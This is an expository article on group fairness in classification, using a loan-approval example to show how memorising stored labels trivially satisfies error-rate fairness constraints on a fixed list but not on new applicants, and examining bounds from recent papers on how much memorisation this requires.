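# Trivial fair classifiers: how memorised corrections satisfy fairness constraints, and limits on accuracy as a remedy

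## Group fairness, optimal classifiers and post-processing

Group fairness is a family of statistical requirements on classifiers, the rules or trained models that sort people into categories such as "will repay the loan" and "will not". A classifier meets one of these requirements when a particular rate, such as the share of applicants it approves, is the same across groups defined by sex, race, age or a similar attribute. Psychometricians used comparable criteria in the 1960s and 1970s to judge whether educational tests were biased. Machine-learning researchers adopted the idea in the 2010s, as trained models spread into lending, hiring and criminal justice.

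A classifier can meet some of these requirements without learning anything about new people. Anyone who has the true answers for a list of people can store them in a correction table and use it to correct the classifier's errors. The classifier then makes no errors on that list, so its error rates there are the same for every group. One proposed remedy, the accuracy limit, rules out any fair procedure that is more accurate on any group than the best possible predictor. Both ideas depend on what the fairness measures count and on what "best possible" means.

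### Two groups of loan applicants

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the chapter *Classification* of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, introduce the subject with a lender who must guess whether an applicant will repay. The lender sees the applicant's features, X, such as income and credit history. The applicant also belongs to a group, G. The true label, Y, is 1 if the person repays and 0 if not, and the lender learns it only later. A classifier turns X into a prediction, Ŷ, which is also 1 or 0. A base classifier is an existing classifier whose predictions someone wants to make fairer.

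Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for loans. The lender gives all of them loans regardless of the prediction, so every true label is eventually recorded. Comparing predictions with outcomes gives four counts for each group, which make up its confusion matrix.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives: repay, predicted to repay | 560 | 300 |
| False negatives: repay, predicted to default | 40 | 100 |
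| True negatives: default, predicted to default | 340 | 500 |
| False positives: default, predicted to repay | 60 | 100 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The rates used here are all ratios of these counts. Group accuracy is the share of a group whose label the classifier predicts correctly, P(Ŷ = Y | G = g), where the bar means "among people for whom". In group A it is (560 + 340) / 1,000, or 0.90. The true positive rate is the share of actual repayers the classifier predicts will repay, and the false positive rate is the share of actual defaulters it predicts will repay. The selection rate is the share of the whole group it predicts will repay. The base rate, the share of the group who actually repay, does not depend on the classifier. A disparity is the difference between the groups in one of these rates.

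| | Group A | Group B | Disparity (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 600 / 1,000 = 0.60 | 400 / 1,000 = 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy | 900 / 1,000 = 0.90 | 800 / 1,000 = 0.80 | 0.10 |
| True positive rate | 560 / 600 = 0.933 | 300 / 400 = 0.75 | 0.183 |
| False positive rate | 60 / 400 = 0.15 | 100 / 600 = 0.167 | −0.017 |
| Selection rate | 620 / 1,000 = 0.62 | 400 / 1,000 = 0.40 | 0.22 |

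A creditworthy applicant from group B thus has a one in four chance of being wrongly rejected, compared with one in fifteen for a creditworthy applicant from group A.

### The fairness measures

Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).

The base classifier misses demographic parity by 0.22. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that this measure ignores the true label. A lender could choose applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still satisfy it by selecting the same percentage of each. Perfect prediction also violates parity whenever base rates differ, because a lender who foresaw every outcome would select 60% of group A and 40% of group B.

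Their alternative is equalised odds, under which the prediction may depend on group only through the true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

For y = 1, this means that the groups have equal true positive rates, and for y = 0, equal false positive rates. Equal opportunity is weaker because it requires only the y = 1 condition, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. In the example, the base classifier's false positive rates are nearly equal, but its true positive rates differ by 0.183, so it fails both equalised odds and equal opportunity.

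The term "equal opportunity" has more than one definition. *When Can Memorization Improve Fairness?* (Pepin, Igel and Selvan, 2024) requires equal accuracy across groups for every true label, and *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) lists both this version and one that applies to a single label. With two labels, the broader version is equivalent to equalised odds, because accuracy on the negative label is one minus the false positive rate. With three or more labels, equalised odds is stricter, because it also requires the rate of each kind of error to be equal across groups.

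Equal group accuracy is a requirement in its own right. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, list it as accuracy parity. It does not follow from equalised odds, because accuracy mixes the two error rates in proportions set by the base rate:

accuracy = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate).

If both groups had a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2, equalised odds would hold exactly, yet accuracy would be 0.86 in group A and 0.84 in group B. Perfect prediction is one case that satisfies both equalised odds and equal accuracy. Hardt and colleagues consider it a merit of equalised odds that the perfect predictor is always allowed. A correction table relies on this same property to satisfy the constraint.

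Hardt and colleagues call all these measures oblivious because they depend only on the joint distribution of prediction, group and true label, not on the features or rule the classifier used. In the loan example, eight counts determine all of them. Hardt and colleagues defend this as a practical necessity, since outsiders often cannot inspect a proprietary score. The drawback is that the measures cannot distinguish between two classifiers with the same eight counts, even if one found a pattern in credit histories and the other looked up applicants' names.

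### The optimal classifier

A classifier that works from features cannot avoid errors on people who share the same features but have different outcomes. Suppose 100 applicants from group B have identical features, and 75 of them will repay. A classifier that sees only features and group must give them all the same chance of approval, p. On average, it makes 75p + 25(1 − p) correct predictions. This is highest when it approves everyone, which gives 75 correct predictions and 25 errors. It could avoid those errors only if it had information that distinguished the applicants who will repay from those who won't.

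A label-blind classifier is one under this restriction: its output depends on a person's features and group, possibly with some added randomness, but not, once these are fixed, on the true label. The most accurate label-blind classifier for a population is the optimal classifier, or Bayes-optimal classifier. Write η(x, g) for P(Y = 1 | X = x, G = g), the probability that someone with features x in group g repays. The optimal classifier then picks the likelier label, as Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, set out:

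predict 1 if η(x, g) ≥ 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

Among people with the same features and group, the optimal classifier is right with probability η or 1 − η, whichever is larger. Its error rate over the whole population is therefore the average of the smaller probability, which is zero only if features and group determine the outcome for practically everyone.

Because the rule uses group membership, it makes the best choice for each group separately. A classifier that cannot use group membership may have to sacrifice accuracy in one group for accuracy in the other when the same credit history predicts repayment in one and default in the other.

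We assume that the base classifier in the loan example is optimal in both groups, as it would be in the following simple population. Each applicant has either a strong or a weak credit file. In group A, 62% of applicants have a strong file, and 560 out of every 620 of them repay, compared with 40 out of every 380 applicants with a weak file. In group B, 40% have a strong file, and three quarters of them repay, compared with one in six of the others. In both groups, the likelier label is "repay" for strong files and "default" for weak ones, and predicting these labels gives the confusion matrices above.

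So an optimal classifier can be 0.90 accurate for one group and 0.80 accurate for another. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, explain such gaps by splitting a group's expected error into variance, bias and noise. Variance comes from which training data the developer happened to have, and bias from a type of model too rigid to fit the group. Noise is the error that even the optimal classifier makes. An optimal classifier has no bias or variance, so the accuracy gap in the loan example comes entirely from a difference in noise, which is 0.20 in group B and 0.10 in group A.

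Noise in this sense depends on the features used. Chen and colleagues treat it as the effect of unmeasured variables, and they show that when it differs between groups, no model can equalise expected error without more information or a departure from the optimal classifier. They prefer to collect the missing variables. If income and credit history are less informative about applicants in group B, perhaps because more of them are paid irregularly, a record of rent payments might both narrow the gap in error and raise accuracy.

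Outside constructed examples, the optimal classifier is hard to identify because nobody observes η directly and, with many features, most combinations of values occur once or never in the data. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that, for this reason, experimenters often cannot estimate noise or bias directly. Barocas and colleagues, however, cite the conventional wisdom that some standard methods, such as gradient-boosted decision trees, come close to optimal on tables with many more rows than columns.

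### Post-processing

A developer who wants a fairer classifier can intervene at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training procedure, and post-processing changes only the trained classifier's outputs. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, considers post-processing the natural choice for proprietary or older systems already in use, because it doesn't require retraining the model or access to its internals.

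In the standard version, due to Hardt and colleagues, the new prediction depends only on the old one and the person's group, and it can be partly random. Four probabilities define the rule, giving the chance of approval for each combination of old prediction and group. The developer needs labelled data to choose these probabilities, but the finished rule doesn't use labels, so it is label-blind. Finding the most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity or equalised odds is a small linear programme.

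In the loan example, optimal post-processing for equal opportunity leaves group B's decisions unchanged and withdraws 19.6% of group A's approvals at random. This lowers group A's true positive rate from 0.933 to 0.75, matching group B's. About 122 people lose their approval, roughly 110 of whom would have repaid, and correct predictions in group A fall from 900 to about 802. The developer could instead raise group B's rate to 0.933 by approving rejected applicants at random, but that would lose about 293 correct predictions instead of 98.

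Chen and colleagues call randomised corrections of this kind unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is. Hardt and colleagues see some good in the loss these corrections cause, since it gives the decision maker a reason to gather better data on the group whose outcomes it predicts badly. That argument is weaker in the loan example than in general, because 110 creditworthy people in group A bear much of the loss and have no influence over the lender's data.

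Coin tosses are often avoidable when the base classifier supplies a graded score. If the values of η are spread continuously, the most accurate classifier within a given disparity still uses a cut-off on η, but the cut-off moves away from 1/2 by a different amount in each group. For statistical parity between two groups of equal size, Sharma and colleagues' formula gives cut-offs of 1/2 + λ for the group with the higher selection rate and 1/2 − λ for the other, where λ grows as the permitted disparity shrinks. Hardt and colleagues proved more generally that, for any oblivious requirement, some post-processing of the optimal score is as accurate as any label-blind classifier that meets the requirement. This guarantee does not hold for a poor score, and training with the constraint built in can then do better.

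A correction table also changes outputs after training, so it counts as post-processing in the broad sense. Unlike standard post-processing, it uses the stored labels of particular people.

### A list of people and the population behind it

The formulas above can refer to either a finite list, such as the 2,000 applicants, or the population from which the applicants came. We get the list's rates by counting. Barocas and colleagues represent the population as a probability distribution, which is a table that gives a weight to every combination of features, group and label. A lender who wants to know how the next applicant will fare needs the population rates, which the list only estimates.

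The two differ only by chance. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, derive a confidence interval for the statistical parity disparity. For the loan example, the 95% interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.26. With the same rates but 100 applicants in each group, it would run from about 0.08 to 0.36. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) reports that, on some data sets, the fairness measures of a single trained classifier varied widely across repeated samples of 1,000 people.

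A second source of difference arises when the developer used the list to build or adjust the classifier, which may then fit the list better than it fits the population. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) define the fairness generalisation error as the expected disparity on fresh data minus the disparity on the training list. They measured it on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants in the United States, for ordinary training and for three methods that penalise disparity during training. All four showed less disparity on the training list than on new cases, especially when the list was short. In some settings, a fairness method had twice the fairness generalisation error of ordinary training. The usual safeguard is to measure disparity on held-out data, which are labelled cases not used to build or adjust the classifier.

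We can assume that the counts in the loan example match the population rates exactly, so that chance plays no role. The base classifier then has an accuracy of 0.90 for group A and 0.80 for group B, both on the 2,000 listed applicants and on future ones, and no label-blind classifier can do better on new applicants from either group. For the listed applicants, the lender already knows which 300 predictions were wrong.

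## How stored corrections remove differences in accuracy

The lender in the loan example can remove the whole 0.10 difference in accuracy just by storing corrections for the classifier's 300 mistakes, without retraining it or learning anything more about credit.

### Building the correction table

The lender runs the base classifier on the 2,000 applicants and compares each prediction with the recorded outcome. When the two differ, it stores the applicant's account number in a table. The table covers 40 people from group A who were predicted to default but repaid, and 60 who were predicted to repay but defaulted. From group B, it covers 100 of each kind. From then on, the lender looks up a person's account number before using a prediction, and reverses the prediction if the number is in the table.

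The table has to identify people individually, because credit files do not distinguish the wrong predictions from the right ones. In group B, 100 of the 400 applicants with strong files defaulted. Reversing the prediction for every strong file would correct the predictions for those 100 but make the other 300 wrong.

To prove that the procedure works, write Ŷᵢ for the base prediction for applicant i, Yᵢ for the true label and T for the set of people in the table. The corrected prediction is

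Ỹᵢ = 1 − Ŷᵢ if i is in T, and Ỹᵢ = Ŷᵢ if not.

Take any of the 2,000 applicants. If i is in T, the base prediction was wrong. There are only two labels, so the true one is 1 − Ŷᵢ, which is the corrected prediction. If i is not in T, the base prediction was right, and the procedure leaves it alone. In both cases Ỹᵢ = Yᵢ. (With three or more labels, knowing that a prediction is wrong does not settle which label is right, so the table would have to store the true label itself.)

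Accuracy and the true positive rate are therefore 1 in both groups, and the false positive rate is 0. All three disparities are 0, so equal accuracy, equal opportunity and equalised odds hold exactly. No subgroup contains an error, so an auditor who divides the same 2,000 people in any other way, for instance by age and sex together, will also find no difference in error rates.

The proof holds for any base classifier, and a more accurate one only makes the table shorter. If the lender started from a rule that approves everyone, the rule would be wrong about 400 people in group A and 600 in group B. The table would then need 1,000 entries instead of 300, but the corrected predictions would be the same.

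### Selection rates stay unequal

In group A, the table changes 40 rejections to approvals and 60 approvals to rejections, so approvals fall from 620 to 600. In group B, it makes 100 changes in each direction, so approvals stay at 400. The selection rates are now 0.60 and 0.40. The disparity falls only from 0.22 to 0.20 because perfect predictions reproduce the difference in base rates.

The lender could store further changes to reach demographic parity on the list, but each would replace a correct decision with a wrong one. Closing a gap of 200 approvals takes at least 200 wrong decisions, such as rejecting 100 people in group A who repaid and approving 100 in group B who did not. Stored labels can satisfy a fairness measure without causing errors only if perfect prediction satisfies it.

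### The exception in the impossibility theorem

Perfect prediction also has a special place in the best-known negative result about fairness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider scores that estimate a probability, here the probability of repayment. They state three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among the people in a group who receive the score v, a share v repay.
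- Balance for the positive class: people who repay have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who default have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions generalise equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction.

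The proof is short. Calibration makes the sum of the scores in a group equal to the number of people in it who repay. Let x be the average score of those who default and y the average score of those who repay. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups. Dividing each group's total by its size gives, for the loan example,

group A: 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6

group B: 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone who defaults gets a score of 0 and everyone who repays gets a score of 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would allow other solutions.

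If the lender scores each applicant by the repayment rate for that person's group and type of credit file, the score is calibrated by construction. But, as expected, people who repay then have a higher average score in group A (0.85) than in group B (0.60).

The corrected predictions, read as scores of 0 and 1, meet all three conditions on the 2,000 applicants, even though the base rates are 0.60 and 0.40. The theorem allows this because it makes an exception for perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues define prediction as perfect when, for every combination of features, the share of people who repay is exactly 0 or 1. In their model, the scoring procedure cannot distinguish between people with the same features. The loan population does not meet this definition, since three quarters of the group B applicants with strong files repay. The table meets it only by using the account number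 as an extra feature, which gives each of the 2,000 people a unique combination of features with a repayment rate of 0 or 1. For everyone else, the account number carries no information about repayment, and the theorem applies as before.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive the same result in another way and call the perfect score degenerate because it requires an outcome that can be predicted without error. If a calibrated score is balanced in both classes while base rates differ, an auditor can therefore conclude that its scores on that list are perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which nearly meeting all three conditions implies nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. In a field as uncertain as lending, perfect scores are more likely to come from stored labels than from skill.

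### Correcting only some of the errors

A lender who wants to avoid that suspicion can use a shorter table, because equal accuracy does not require perfect accuracy. Group A's accuracy is already 0.90, so the lender can leave it unchanged and correct any 100 of group B's 200 errors, which raises group B from 0.80 to 0.90.

| | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate |
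|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, no corrections | 0.90 | 0.933 | 0.150 | 0.620 |
| Group B, no corrections | 0.80 | 0.750 | 0.167 | 0.400 |
| Group B, approve 100 rejected people who repaid | 0.90 | 1.000 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| Group B, reject 100 approved people who defaulted | 0.90 | 0.750 | 0.000 | 0.300 |
| Group B, correct 73 rejections and 27 approvals | 0.90 | 0.933 | 0.122 | 0.446 |

The options affect group B very differently. If the lender corrects only approvals, accuracy becomes equal, but the group gets 300 loans instead of 400, and its members who would repay are no better off than before. The mixed table in the last row equalises accuracy and brings the true positive rates to within 0.001 of each other, so it satisfies equal opportunity for practical purposes.

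The mixed table also looks better than standard post-processing for equal opportunity, because it adds 100 correct predictions, whereas post-processing reduced the lender's correct predictions on the same list by about 98.

Pepin and colleagues describe a situation that gives someone a reason to do this. An organisation invites bids for a model that must meet a fairness measure. A contractor with an unfair model sends one subgroup to a specialised model that performs extremely well, so that the group average passes. Pepin and colleagues call this "gaming the metric" and treat memorisation as its extreme case, in which predictions for the chosen subgroup are perfect and the remaining disparity depends on the subgroup's share of the population. The practice creates a new inequality inside the group. Under any of the partial tables above, 100 members of group B get a corrected decision and 100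 others keep a wrong one, solely because of whom the lender chose to store.

### What happens to new applicants

Another 2,000 people from the same population then apply, 1,000 from each group. None of them is in either table, so the lender uses the base classifier's prediction for all of them.

| | Accuracy on the original list (A, B) | Disparity | Expected accuracy on new applicants (A, B) | Disparity |
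|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base classifier | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.10 |
| With 100 corrections | 0.90, 0.90 | 0 | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.10 |
| With 300 corrections | 1.00, 1.00 | 0 | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.10 |

The other disparities also return, including the 0.183 difference in true positive rates. These figures would vary a little by chance, but the observed difference in accuracy would lie between 0.07 and 0.13 in about 95% of batches of this size, so a lender who checked the corrected classifier on new cases would be very likely to notice it. Laakom and colleagues' fairness generalisation error, applied to accuracy, is 0.10 for both tables, which is the base classifier's entire disparity.

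Matching people by their features instead of their account numbers would not help. Suppose a new applicant from group B has the same strong credit file as someone in the table who defaulted. The new applicant still repays with probability 0.75, so the reversed prediction would be wrong three times out of four. The base classifier in this example is optimal, so reversing its predictions based on other people's outcomes cannot raise its expected accuracy on new people.

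Large neural networks can fit their training data so closely that they act like a correction table for the people in it. In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) studied MinDiff, a training method that adds a penalty for differences in error rates between groups. A network that makes no errors on its training data has no such differences to penalise, so the penalty effectively disappears. The researchers call the result an "illusion of fairness" and note that it does not extend to demographic parity, for the reason given above. In their experiment with photographs of birds, MinDiff substantially reduced the difference in false negative rates for small networks but barely changed it for large ones.

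*Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern for chest X-rays. It measures performance by the area under the curve, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For one lung condition, this was 0.996 for both men and women on the training images, but 0.896 for men and 0.808 for women on the test images. The size of that gap is doubtful because the test set had only 234 images. On a validation set of roughly 45,000 images, the gap was 0.006, though performance for both sexes had dropped to about 0.68. The experiment clearly shows that equality on the training images came from fitting them closely, but the size of the disparity on other images is much less clear. The paper's work on face recognition gives firmer evidence about disparity beyond the training data. A penalty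 on unequal losses made the model fairer on the training faces, but the accuracy gap on people it had not seen stayed close to its original size.

Unlike the table, a network that fits its training data perfectly may also predict well for new people. Veldanda and colleagues found that, without MinDiff, their largest networks had low test error. A model can therefore achieve equality on the training data whether it has learned well or not at all. In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) uses a worst-case bound to argue that no learning method can guarantee low disparity on new cases for every population, even where a perfectly fair and accurate rule exists.

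### Why the constraint accepts the table

The corrected classifier is a trivial solution because anyone with the labels can produce one for any list and any base classifier, and it passes the test by copying the answers the test uses. For a person whose answer is not in the table, it gives the base classifier's prediction.

Hardt and colleagues mention that giving everyone the same prediction also satisfies equalised odds trivially. Approving all applicants, for example, makes the true and false positive rates both 1 in each group. A developer can exclude that solution by asking for the most accurate classifier that meets the constraint. But this criterion would select the full table over every real predictor, because the table's measured accuracy is 1. Standard post-processing avoids the problem because its finished rule cannot look up individuals.

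Without such a restriction, the constraint cannot exclude the table. Imagine two lenders with the same base classifier. The first uses rent records for group B to build a better classifier, which is right for about 90% of that group, including future applicants. The second stores 100 corrections. Suppose both end up with 350 true positives, 50 false negatives, 550 true negatives and 50 false positives in group B, and with the original counts in group A. Every group average is a ratio of these counts, so if a constraint only requires some of the averages to be equal, either both classifiers satisfy it or neither does. Yet on the next 2,000 applicants, the first lender's classifier will have an accuracy disparity of 0 and the second's will have a disparity of 0.10.

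Requiring more error rates to be equal would not distinguish them either, as long as the counts are the same. More generally, Matsui Smola and Smola prove that meeting a finite list of criteria cannot certify fairness when the groups' data differ.

Stating the constraint for the whole population instead of a list only partly helps. A table of 300 account numbers has no effect on averages over an unlimited stream of applicants, so the classifier would then fail the constraint, as it should. In theory, however, a rule that uses everyone's true label could still satisfy an equality between population averages. In practice, the lender has to estimate those averages from held-out data.

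Sometimes no held-out data exist. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, examine American discrimination cases in which a plaintiff tries to show that a firm could have used an equally effective procedure with a smaller difference in selection rates. A court might measure accuracy on the firm's original data, where the labels are known, and selection rates on the people who applied later. If no two applicants are identical, a rule can pass both tests perfectly by selecting everyone with a positive label in the original data and every later applicant. On a single dataset with unequal base rates, a perfectly accurate rule could not have equal selection rates, but this rule avoids that limit because the two tests use different people.

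Laufer and colleagues expect any reasonable court to reject such a rule, but they see no clear boundary between it and ordinary models. For example, a nearest-neighbour model is a standard method for predicting outcomes for new people. It gives each person the label of the most similar person in its training data, so it also makes no errors on that data.

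## How much must be memorised, and whether trained models do it

The lender's full table has 300 entries, more than it needs to equalise error rates. Pepin and colleagues calculate what share of a population a classifier must predict perfectly to eliminate the disparity.

The analysis divides the population into a memorised part, for which the classifier always gives the true label, and a remainder, for which it gives the base classifier's prediction. The analysis does not use features, so the results apply equally to a stored table, an overfitted network and a specialised model that happens to be perfect on one kind of applicant.

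### The disparity that remains

Consider only the people with one true label, say those who repay. Let m be the share of them in the memorised part, and e the base classifier's error rate among the others. Memorised people contribute no errors, so the overall error rate is (1 − m)e. With subscripts for the two groups, the difference in true positive rates, A minus B, is

(1 − m_B)e_B − (1 − m_A)e_A.

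Theorem 8 in the paper is equivalent to this expression, with counterparts for the other fairness measures. Rearranging it separates two effects:

(1 − m_B)(e_B − e_A) + e_A(m_A − m_B).

The first term is the base classifier's disparity, which shrinks as the memorised share of group B grows. The second comes from memorising one group more than the other, and it can create a disparity where none existed. Pepin and colleagues give the example of someone who adjusts a language model's prompt until it handles every case in a small development set. Suppose the error rate elsewhere is 0.2 in both groups, and the development set covers 30% of group A's positive cases but 10% of group B's. The system then has a true positive rate 0.04 higher for group A.

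### Equal opportunity in the loan example

Pepin and colleagues' version of equal opportunity covers both labels, and group B has the higher error rate on both. The solution with the least memorisation memorises none of group A and just enough of group B to lower its error rate to group A's. Setting (1 − m_B)e_B equal to e_A gives m_B = (e_B − e_A) / e_B.

| True label | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | Share of B to memorise | People |
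|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repay | 0.067 | 0.250 | 73.3% of 400 | 293 |
| Default | 0.150 | 0.167 | 10% of 600 | 60 |

The total is 353 people, or 17.7% of the 2,000. Corollary 13 gives the same figure. It states that a solution exists if the memorised share of the population is at least

Σ P(group B, label y) × (e_B − e_A) / e_B,

where the sum runs over the labels and each label has its own error rates, and if the share also meets the same condition with the groups swapped. Here the swapped condition is negative, so it has no effect.

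Corollary 14 gives a share below which no solution exists. This bound is group B's share of the population times the smallest of the ratios (e_B − e_A) / e_B, which is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. The bound is loose, because every share below 17.7% fails as long as the error rates in the table hold for everyone outside the memorised part. Under that condition, memorising anyone in group A only increases how much of group B must be memorised.

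Corollary 13 holds only if the same group has the higher error rate for every label, a condition the paper omits. Suppose group A's error rates are 0.1 for people who repay and 0.2 for people who default, group B's are the reverse, and the four combinations of group and label are equally common. Both sums in the corollary are then negative, which would mean that no memorisation is necessary, even though the groups' error rates differ by 0.1 for each label. The true minimum is to memorise 25% of people, made up of half of group B's repayers and half of group A's defaulters. The proof fails because it uses the larger of two upper limits, when a solution has to respect both.

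### Picking out the errors

If the lender chooses the 293 repayers at random, the base classifier had already predicted 220 of them correctly, so memorising them changes only 73 predictions. It had also predicted 50 of the 60 defaulters correctly, so memorising those changes 10.

A lender who knows which predictions are wrong can store only those 83 corrections and skip the other 270 people. These corrections raise group B's true positive rate to 0.93 and lower its false positive rate to 0.15, matching group A's rates. Group B's accuracy, 0.883, stays slightly below group A's 0.90 because the base rates differ. The table covers 4.2% of the applicants, less than the 5% that Corollary 14 seemed to require.

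The two results do not conflict, because e is the error rate among people outside the memorised part, and memorising people the classifier gets wrong lowers it. After the lender removes 73 wrong rejections, 327 of group B's repayers remain, with 27 errors among them. Their error rate falls from 0.25 to 0.082, and the rate for defaulters falls from 0.167 to 0.153. With these rates, Corollary 13 requires a memorised share of 4.2%, and Corollary 14 rules out only shares below 0.8%. Pepin and colleagues warn that the base classifier's rates can depend on which people are memorised.

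This limits one use they suggest for the lower bounds. An organisation putting a model out to tender could use the bounds to judge how much of the population a contractor's specialised model would have to cover, and so how tempting gaming would be. The 5% figure applies to a contractor who cannot tell in advance which predictions are wrong, but one who has the test labels needs to memorise fewer than a quarter as many people as random memorisation would require.

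### Inequality within the group

Random memorisation removes the risk of a wrong rejection for 293 of group B's 400 repayers. The other 107 still face a risk of 25%, almost four times the 6.7% that applies throughout group A. Averaged over all 400, group B's risk is also 6.7%, so the classifier satisfies the measure. The measure can be gamed because eliminating the risk for some people can lower the average as much as moderately reducing it for everyone.

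In *Multiplicative Metric Fairness Under Composition*, Mossé (2023) traces the weakness to the arithmetic mean. Parity measures constrain only a group's average chance of acceptance, so good treatment of some members can offset bad treatment of others. Mossé proposes comparing geometric means instead. If two people each have a 50% chance of a loan, both means are 0.5. If one has a 90% chance and the other 10%, the arithmetic mean is still 0.5, but the geometric mean is 0.3. The United Nations made the same change to its Human Development Index in 2010 so that a poor result in health or education would weigh more heavily.

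The geometric mean does not help against a correction table. Mossé points out that a group's geometric mean is zero if anyone in the group has no chance of acceptance. A table turns every prediction into a definite yes or no, so any two groups that each contain a rejected applicant both have a geometric mean of zero.

### Statistical parity

For statistical parity, Pepin and colleagues' Corollary 10 compares how often the classifier predicts each label in the two groups. The base classifier rejects 38% of group A and 60% of group B, so memorising a share of 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.38) / 0.60, or 18.3%, is sufficient. This figure comes from memorising 367 of group B's repayers and assuming that the base classifier approves 40% of the rest of the group, which would produce the required 620 approvals.

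In the loan example, no choice of people to memorise makes that possible. Group B has 400 approvals and needs 220 more, but memorisation changes only wrong predictions, and the base classifier wrongly rejected just 100 people in group B. The lender gets closest to parity by correcting those 100 and the 60 wrong approvals in group A, which gives selection rates of 0.56 for group A and 0.50 for group B, compared with 0.60 and 0.40 under the full table. The corollary treats the base classifier's selection rate outside the memorised part as given, but here the population contains too few errors for that rate to stay at 0.40.

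Corollary 11 is meant to give the matching lower bound, using the smallest of the ratios instead of the largest. But a group with a higher rejection rate has a lower approval rate, so one of the ratios is always negative unless the groups already have equal rates. The corollary therefore never rules anything out, and the paper gives the organisation in the tender example no useful lower bound for statistical parity.

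### Equalised odds with several labels

Pepin and colleagues conclude in their Theorem 15 that memorisation can achieve equalised odds only in special cases, and then only if the memorised part is one particular size.

With two labels, equalised odds is the same requirement as equal opportunity as the paper defines it, so Theorem 15 ought to agree with Theorem 12, which describes every solution for equal opportunity. In the loan example, Theorem 12 allows any share from 17.7% upwards, whereas Theorem 15 allows only 83.3%. The 83.3% solution is valid. It memorises, for example, 75% of group A's repayers and 93.3% of group B's, which leaves an error rate of 1.7% in both groups. But the solution with 353 people also satisfies equalised odds, so Theorem 15's claim that its solution is unique is false.

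The mistake is in one line of the proof, which uses one minus the rate of a particular error instead of the rate itself. The corrected condition requires that, for each true label, the base classifier's errors are spread over the wrong labels in the same proportions in both groups. Suppose the labels are "on time", "late" and "default". If the classifier mistakes group A's punctual payers for late payers three times as often as for defaulters, it must do the same in group B. Otherwise the lender has to memorise everyone who pays on time, unless it can pick out individual errors. With two labels, there is only one wrong label for each true label, so the condition always holds. The paper's pessimistic conclusion about equalised odds is therefore justified for three or more labels, but not for two, the case considered in most fairness research.

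### Signs of memorisation in trained models

A trained model has no table to inspect, so researchers infer memorisation from the gap between its performance on people in its training data and its performance on people outside it.

The standard reference is *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (Chang and Shokri, 2020). Chang and Shokri generated 2,500 artificial records in two groups. The smallest subgroup, minority-group records with a negative label, made up about 2% of the data, or 50 records. For each of 30 random splits, they trained small neural networks on half of the records and tested them on the other half. Some networks had no fairness constraint. Others had to satisfy equalised odds on the training data to within 0.001, using a method that trains a series of models and chooses among them at random.

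The constraint reduced the disparity from 0.373 to 0.001 on the training data, but only from 0.430 to 0.275 on the test data. The results for the smallest subgroup show why the reduction was smaller on the test data.

| Constraint | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 41.6% |
| Equalised odds | 81.2% | 53.8% |
| Equal true positive rates only | 47.4% | 39.1% |

Equalised odds raised the subgroup's training accuracy by 33 percentage points and its test accuracy by 12. Over a third of the improvement therefore carried over to people outside the training data, whereas none would have with a correction table.

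The rest is hard to attribute to chance because the comparison is largely between the same people with and without training on their labels. Each person was in the training half in about 15 of the 30 splits and in the test half in the others. Chang and Shokri also measured memorisation directly, as the change in the model's loss on a person when that person's record is added to the training set. The constraint doubled this change for the smallest subgroup.

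Their other measure is the success of a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's loss on a person whether that person was in the training data. For the smallest subgroup, success rose from 61.8% without the constraint to 69.2% with it. The right baseline is about 58% rather than 50%, because the attack uses whichever loss threshold works best. With only about 25 people from the training data and 25 from outside it, the best threshold would be right about 58% of the time even if the model treated them all alike. The success rate without the constraint is only slightly above that, so the evidence of memorisation is the rise when the constraint is added.

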